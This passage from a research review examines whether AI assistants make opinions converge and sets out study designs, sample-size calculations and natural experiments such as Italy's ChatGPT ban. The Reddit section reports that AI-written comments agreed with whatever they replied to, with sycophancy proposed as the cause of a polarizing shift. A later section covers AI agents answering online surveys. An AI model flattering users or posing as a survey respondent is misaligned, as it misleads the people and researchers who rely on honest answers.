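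The other evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models through another website. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages. For ideas about morality, politics or religion, variety declined over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed toward less variety after a switch, but only two were statistically significant.

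These are signs of a change in what people typed, not necessarily in what they believed. Someone can stop asking about religion without changing their religious views. A new version could also change how people phrase requests because it behaves differently, even if it learned nothing from earlier users. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

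Learning from users could also make assistants' opinions differ more. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, one from a 90 percent Democratic audience and the other from a 90 percent Republican audience. Afterward, the two models in a pair chose different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. If such models then attracted more of the users who agreed with them, their opinions would differ even more, and the scenario with assistants at 30 and 70 would apply to parties instead of countries.

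Current audiences are much less divided than that. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues cite, Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, but only by about 10 to 20 percentage points. With two assistants and equal numbers of each party, a 20-point gap would mean audiences split 60 to 40. Companies can also weaken the effect by pooling feedback. In a test with one small model, training both copies on feedback from the whole population cut the share of differing answers from 32 percent to 4 percent.

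## Research designs that could detect convergence early

Estimates of how much assistants could change opinion vary widely, mainly because nobody has followed users over several years. Researchers could narrow the estimates without waiting that long, because access to assistants still differs by place, price and date. Some of these differences allow the same kinds of comparison that economists made with television.

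### What to measure

Researchers need to measure the spread of answers within each society and the distance between societies, as well as the averages. They should also choose their questions in advance, because someone who tests 40 questions at the usual 5 percent threshold will find about two "significant" changes even if assistants have no effect. The best questions are those on which researchers already know the assistants' position, such as whether divorce or euthanasia is justifiable. Researchers can then test whether people move toward that position and whether those furthest from it move most, as they should if assistants are causing convergence. Because companies keep updating their assistants, researchers would have to ask the assistants the same questions in every survey round, in the participants' languages. They could also include some questions that people rarely ask assistants.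 If the spread of answers falls just as much on those, something else is probably responsible.

Spread can also fall because the average moved. If a group's average rises from 80 to 90 on a 100-point scale, its members have less room to differ at the top. A related problem in biology is that groups with higher averages tend to vary more, and *Understanding variability* corrects for it by dividing the SD by the average. That correction doesn't suit opinion scales, because their zero point is arbitrary. *One dataset, four meta-analyses* recommends the logarithm of the ratio of two SDs for questions about absolute spread. This works for opinions if the averages stay well away from the ends of the scale.

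### How many people a study needs

For a shift in the average, the standard formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the shift in SD units. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting a shift of 0.034 SD, the effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income, takes about 13,600 people in each of two groups. Velez and colleagues had 3,160 people in all, which helps explain why they could barely distinguish that shift from zero.

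For a change in spread, *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation (2014)* describes a test that compares the logarithms of the two groups' variances. For small changes, the test implies that

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (k − 1) / (2 × g²)

where g is the proportional fall in the SD, so that 0.05 means 5 percent. The kurtosis, k, reflects how many answers lie far from the average. It is 3 for a bell-shaped distribution and about 1.8 if people are spread evenly along the scale.

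| Change to detect | Shape of opinion | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Average shifts by 0.034 SD | Any | 13,600 |
| SD falls by 5 percent | Bell-shaped | 3,100 |
| SD falls by 5 percent | Evenly spread | 1,250 |
| SD falls by 1 percent | Bell-shaped | 78,000 |
| SD falls by 1 percent | Evenly spread | 31,000 |
| Gap of 1 SD between two countries shrinks by 5 percent | Any | 12,500 (four groups) |

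The last row requires a group with an assistant and a group without one in each country. All the figures assume that researchers assign individuals at random, that everyone follows the assignment, and that each person answers once.

With the middle values of p and r from the model of lasting influence, six months of regular use would reduce the SD by about 1 percent on a political question and 5 percent on a moral one, so both are realistic targets for a study. Researchers have good reason to start with personal morality, because a study could detect the larger fall with several thousand people but might need more than 100,000 to detect the smaller one.

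Surveying the same people before and after reduces the sample a study needs, but less for measuring the spread of opinion than for measuring the average. If people's two answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the sample needed by about half for an average, but by only about a quarter for the spread of a bell-shaped distribution.

### Staggered access

An assistant can reach some people before others because of their country, language or a minimum age. A phone company may also give its customers a free subscription, or a school district may ban assistants. Some of these differences in access are closer to random than others. China, Russia and North Korea had blocked ChatGPT by early 2023, but they differ from countries that allowed it in almost every way that could affect opinion. Teenagers a few months above and below an age limit are much more alike, although some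 of the younger ones will lie about their age. A school ban may have little effect on how much students use assistants if they can use them at home.

The petition website Change.org is a good example of staggered access. In October 2023, it gave all users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts petitions with an OpenAI model. Australians got the tool 11 weeks later. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared how petitions changed in each country. They estimate that AI generated over half of the petitions written during those 11 weeks by people with access to the tool.

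The average similarity between two petitions from the same country and week had been 0.240 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the tool raised it by 0.056, or 23 percent. Petitions also became about 50 percent longer, and independent raters thought them better written and more persuasive, but they were no more likely to attract ten signatures. Adding New Zealand and India as comparison countries gave consistent results.

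Unlike most of the broadcast research, this study directly measured how much people's output varied. But, like the essay experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, it measured text, not belief. The same limitation applies to *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English? (2025)*, which found that AI-assisted papers from other countries moved 0.2 to 0.5 percent closer to American ones, depending on the field. AI also doesn't always make text more alike. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI (2026)*, giving randomly chosen students access to AI changed the similarity of their essays by only 0.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

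Researchers who compare places with different access to AI assistants also need larger samples than the table suggests, because people in the same town tend to think alike. Suppose they interview 100 people in each town and the correlation between answers from the same town is 0.02. The sample needed to detect a shift in the average then grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about three. If access differs only between countries, adding countries helps more than interviewing more people in each, which makes little difference.

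### Why simple regressions can mislead

When places get an assistant at different times, the usual regression combines many comparisons into one estimate. In some of them, the comparison group is places that already have the assistant. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects (2021)* calls these "forbidden comparisons" because they can reverse the sign of a real effect if the effect grows over time. The table gives the standard deviation of opinion in three imaginary towns where only an assistant affects opinion.

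| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early town (assistant from year 2) | 20 | 19 | 16 |
| Late town (assistant from year 3) | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Town without an assistant | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A simple regression on the first two towns averages two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the SD fell by 1 in the early town and stayed the same in the late town, so the estimated effect is −1. From year 2 to year 3, the SD fell by 1 in the late town and by 3 in the early town. The early town is now the comparison group, so the late town's smaller fall counts as an increase of 2. The average is +0.5, which would suggest that the assistant made opinion more varied, even though it made opinion more uniform in both towns.

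Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid this by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters at each date:

effect = change in the group since just before it adopted − change over the same period in places without access

The comparison places can be ones that never get access or, in a variant of the method, ones that don't have it yet. With the third town as the comparison, the effect is −1 and then −4 in the early town and −1 in the late town, an average of −2. Researchers can also average the effects by time since adoption to see whether convergence builds up.

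The method still depends on parallel trends. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied it to the minimum wage and teenage employment, they tested that assumption and found evidence against it. The method also needs places without access. In the example, it could not estimate an effect for year 3 without the third town.

The simple regression is often less misleading in practice than this example suggests. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers with both old and new methods. The sign of the estimate changed in 12 to 15 percent of comparisons, often because of noise. Hull estimates a 0.7 to 2.4 percent chance of a statistically significant result in the wrong direction. The new methods are also less precise. Standard errors were on average 40 percent larger with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's,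 equivalent to losing about half the sample, but only 9 percent larger with an alternative that predicts what each place would have looked like without access.

The modern methods are still worth using to study assistants, despite their drawbacks. If assistants' influence accumulates over years, early adopters will keep changing while late adopters start, and forbidden comparisons do the most harm in that situation. *Revisiting Event Study Designs (2021)* explains that the simple regression is most likely to give negative weight to long-run effects, which matter most for convergence.

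### Withdrawal and Italy's ChatGPT ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and Italians lost access to it for four weeks. Nobody had timed the decision to fit a trend in opinion, so the ban let researchers compare Italy with its neighbors. They mostly studied the economy:

- **Programming.** Italian developers' output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology (2023)*. A later version of the work, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI (2024)*, followed 36,000 developers and found mixed effects that depended on their experience. *Beyond Code (2025)* estimated an immediate fall in productivity of 8.7 percent.
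- **Share prices.** Italian companies more exposed to the technology lost about 9 percent of their value compared with less exposed ones, as Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*.
- **Consumer reviews.** Gu and Spann (2025), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, used the ban to study how many reviews people wrote.

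None of these studies tested whether Italians' writing became more varied without ChatGPT. The reviews would be a natural place to look, because ordinary people write them in large numbers and Gu and Spann have already used the ban to study review volume.

The ban is much less useful for studying opinion. Internet searches for "VPN," a tool that can hide a user's location, rose sharply in Italy during the ban, so many people may have kept using ChatGPT. The ban also lasted only about a month. Even if use in 2023 had pulled people 1 percent of the way toward the assistant's position each month, a high rate for most issues, a month without it would have changed the standard deviation of opinion by about 1 percent. Detecting that change would have required surveying about 78,000 people in Italy and as many elsewhere.

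A longer ban might not reveal much more, because the effects of a medium can outlast its use. If an assistant's influence fades by 6 percent each month, almost half remains a year after people stop using it. Finding no change after a ban therefore wouldn't show that the assistant had no effect.

Researchers could also study bans on AI-written content at particular websites. Several communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, banned AI-written answers on different dates after ChatGPT appeared. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities (2026)* found that such answers became less common in those communities but did not disappear. However, the bans restricted only what people could post, so users could still consult ChatGPT about anything.

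### The launch of ChatGPT and political talk on Reddit

The launch of an AI assistant affects everyone at once, so researchers have to find a comparison elsewhere, usually in an earlier year. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, used 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum to compare the three months before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with the same months a year earlier. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how often it used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

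After the launch, comments by liberal users moved about 0.003 points further left, and those by conservative users about 0.003 points further right. Most comments score close to zero, so Wang and colleagues calculate that even this small shift would move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly. The ideological shift was largest among people who seldom commented, whose comments also became longer and more like AI-written text. Comments that looked AI-written tended to agree with whatever they were replying to, and most replies go to like-minded people, so the researchers suggest that sycophancy caused the shift.

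If this is right, ChatGPT made political discussion both more civil and more divided. But Wang and colleagues caution that they measured people's posts, not their beliefs. Their detector is also crude. It gave the average comment only a 29 percent chance of being human-written, even though three of the four periods they studied predate ChatGPT.

The study classified users as liberal or conservative by their comments from June through November 2021, which raises a more serious doubt. Someone who posted only a few comments in that time could land in either group partly by chance, and that person's later comments would tend to be closer to the center. In the comparison year, the months before November 30 fall inside the sorting period and the months after it fall outside, so comments should drift toward the center. In the ChatGPT year, both sets of months fall outside, so this drift should not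 appear. Subtracting the comparison year's change from the ChatGPT year's would then make it look as if people had moved apart after ChatGPT's launch, even if they hadn't.

This problem would be worst among people who seldom comment, and the effect was largest in that group. The problem would also produce a shift in the opposite direction if researchers pretended that ChatGPT had come out six months earlier. Wang and colleagues ran that test to rule out other explanations, and less active users did appear to move in the opposite direction. The shift toward the extremes may therefore come partly or entirely from how the researchers sorted users. The fall in hostility is less open to this objection because they didn't sort users by hostility. A new analysis could settle the question by classifying users from comments posted before both years.

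### Model updates as dated events

Companies regularly replace the model behind an assistant, and the date of each replacement is known. Researchers could ask the old and new versions the same questions, find the issues on which the answers changed most, and check whether users' opinions on those issues then moved in the same direction. People who use a rival assistant would serve as a comparison group. The method works best if a survey panel is already running when the model changes, since companies seldom give much notice.

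Most updates to an assistant are probably too small to have a detectable effect on users' opinions. Suppose a new version's position on an issue moves by 10 points on a scale where opinion has an SD of 20. If users move 5 percent of the way over six months, their average shifts by half a point, or 0.025 SD. Detecting that shift would take about 25,000 users of each assistant. An update can also change an assistant's tone, accuracy and willingness to answer at once, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Qiu and colleagues faced this problem when they studied what people typed after new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came out.

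Researchers could detect small shifts in opinion by combining many issues. If an update moved the assistant left on 20 issues and right on 20 others, users' opinions should shift in the same directions. A news event would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

### Randomized access over months

An experiment on X's feed shows how outsiders can run a randomized study without the company's help. In 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed and one arranged by an algorithm. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the last.

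Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved an index of political views 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. It made them more likely, for example, to see the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the algorithm leading some users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

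The experiment suggests that researchers studying assistants should recruit people who don't yet use one and give them access, because asking regular users to stop may show no effect. Researchers should also expect imperfect compliance. About 85 percent of the experiment's participants said they had mostly kept to their assigned feed, even though the change took only one click. Many people who receive a free subscription to an assistant won't use it, and many in the comparison group will use another one. If the offer raises regular use by only 50 percentage points, the difference between the groups is half as large as the effect on users, and the study needs four times as many people as it would with full compliance.

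The sample would also have to be much larger. About 1,200 people in the X experiment started with the chronological feed, enough to detect an effect of about 0.12 SD but not one much smaller. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a design well suited to the question. One group would get no assistant from the researchers, another would get an ordinary one, and a third would get one instructed to present several perspectives. All three would answer surveys over six months while the researchers recorded the topics they discussed. But the study would include only 600 to 900 people. Even with 300 in each group, it could reliably detect only a shift in the average of at least about 0.23 SD or a fall in the SD of at least about 16 percent, so it would probably miss any effect of a plausible size.

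Experiments like these also take time to publish. Gauthier and colleagues finished their fieldwork in September 2023, and their results appeared in February 2026. An equally slow study of assistants would describe models that few people still used.

### Comparison groups run by developers

AI companies could learn more, and faster, than anyone else. They often test new features on randomly chosen users first, and they could similarly keep a small, randomly chosen group on an older model, or without memory of past conversations, for a year. For a company with a billion users, a group of 1 percent would be 10 million people. If one in a hundred of them answered a survey, the sample of 100,000 would be large enough to detect a 1 percent fall in the standard deviation of opinion.

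Such a comparison would show the effect of a particular model or feature, but not the effect of having an assistant. To measure that, the company would also have to withhold access from some people, who could switch to a rival's assistant.

Outside researchers can rarely use the tests that companies already run. Change.org tested its writing tool on some users for 26 weeks before the full launch. Corpus and colleagues had to exclude those weeks because they didn't know which users had received the tool. If the company had shared the assignments, the researchers could have compared users within the same country instead of relying on Australia as a comparison.

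Researchers who work with a company risk letting it influence which questions they ask. Academics who cooperated with Meta during the 2020 American election replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same when they switched off X's algorithm, and concluded that such a test can miss an influence the algorithm has already had. A company that wanted a reassuring answer could get one by testing only the removal of a feature. Outside researchers would need a say in the design and the right to publish whatever they found.

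### Panels linked to usage logs

Researchers can also ask people for copies of their AI conversations and match these to the same people's survey answers. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) did something similar for another purpose in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matching ChatGPT histories to work records from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of 767 people who had donated their histories, 425 later agreed to share their work records. The study shows that matching is possible, but that asking people for private data a second time can shrink the sample considerably.

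The most useful comparison for detecting convergence would be between one person's views on different subjects. If assistants influence opinion, someone who discussed euthanasia with an assistant but never mentioned divorce should move further toward the assistant's position on euthanasia than on divorce. This controls for many differences between people, such as education or trust in technology. But people may ask about a subject because they are already changing their minds, so the method can measure exposure much better than it can establish cause. It would be strongest inside a randomized experiment, where it could also show how often people raise moral questions.

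### Which designs could give an answer first

| Design | Source of chance variation | Main threat | Time to a first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch or ban in the past, studied through old text | The date | Text may not reflect belief | Weeks to months |
| Developer's comparison group | The company's random assignment | The company controls the test | Three to six months |
| Model update with a panel already running | The date and size of the update | Small effects, other events | Three to six months after an update |
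| Panel linked to usage logs | None, unless access is random | People ask about what they are reconsidering | Six months to a year |
| Randomized access run by outsiders | A lottery | Low compliance, other assistants | One to two years |
| Staggered access by place | Rules, deals and schedules | Few places, unequal trends | Two years or more |

These time estimates are rough and assume that researchers have money and permission. The fastest design measures the wrong thing for most purposes, though it could show researchers where to look. If an AI developer agrees to set up a comparison group, that is the best way to get a quick answer about belief. Otherwise, outside researchers would do best to assign access to an assistant by lottery and ask participants to share their logs.

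Staggered access is the slowest design, but because it compares whole towns, it also captures the effect on people who never use an assistant. If social influence doubles the effect of assistants, only comparisons between whole communities will show the increase.

### Survey answers written by AI

People can now have AI fill in surveys for them, and the results could be mistaken for convergence. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys (2025)* found that AI-written answers shared the same structure, style and tone. Suppose people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, but AI fills in 10 percent of the questionnaires and always gives an answer 5 points from the human average. The measured standard deviation falls to 19, though nobody's opinion has changed. That 5 percent fall is as large as the expected effect of six months' AI use on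 a moral question.

Estimates of how often AI completes online surveys vary widely. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested seven platforms with traps such as instructions in invisible text that only software would read. The share of respondents who failed at least one of the five best tests ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on a service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people who took the survey in person, 2.4 percent failed. Suspicious respondents also changed one of the survey's results, because they rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than other respondents did.

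Sehgal and colleagues found much less of a problem on Prolific. ChatGPT had helped with only 1 percent of 712,930 submissions, and the share had not risen in more than three years. *Hybrid Panels (2026)* reports that 6 percent of German participants on the same site said they used AI to write or choose answers. Both figures can be right, because someone who uses AI only occasionally is counted as a user in a survey but affects few submissions. The choice of platform therefore matters a great deal. If 1 percent of answers came from AI in the example above, the SD would fall by only about 0.5 percent.

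Even a small share of answers written with an assistant could distort a search for a 1 percent change, because those answers would be concentrated in one group. Sehgal and colleagues found that heavier ChatGPT users were more likely to use it on studies, so answers from people with an assistant would look more uniform than answers from people without one. Questioning a random part of each group in person would show how large the distortion is.

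### Shared news events

A war, an election or a pandemic can move opinion in many countries at once, sometimes in the same direction. Zu found that the result of the 2024 American presidential election slightly raised the share of AI conversations that were political, both inside and outside the United States. Someone who saw opinion shift in several countries that month could easily attribute the shift to AI assistants, even if the election had caused it.

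Comparing users with similar nonusers in the same country removes much of this problem because both groups see the same news, though some of it remains if users follow the news more closely. Predicting the direction of change also helps, because an event may push opinion away from the assistants' position. For example, it may push people toward stricter views on immigration when the assistants' position is less strict. A shift toward the assistants' position on many unrelated questions, including ones that were not in the news, would be much harder to explain by events.

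### The loss of people who don't use assistants

Comparison groups of nonusers are shrinking, since about half of American adults already use chatbots. As adoption spreads, the remaining nonusers become less typical, and a change in who belongs to the group can look like a change in opinion. If people with moderate views start using assistants first, for instance, users will seem to have converged and nonusers to have become more extreme, even if nobody has changed their mind.

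Wider use also shrinks the difference that researchers can measure. Suppose 80 percent of people in one region and 60 percent in another use an assistant, and regular use lowers the SD by 5 percent. The SDs of the two regions then differ by only about 1 percent. Detecting that difference takes about 78,000 people in each region, compared with about 3,100 for a difference of 5 percent. Random assignment doesn't solve this if everyone in the comparison group already has an assistant.

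The most urgent step is a large survey of moral opinion in countries and age groups where few people use assistants yet, with permission to contact the same people again. It is also one of the cheapest steps. It is urgent because researchers can't go back and record what people believed before assistants became common. Studies that compare different amounts of use, or different assistants, will still be possible after nearly everyone has one.
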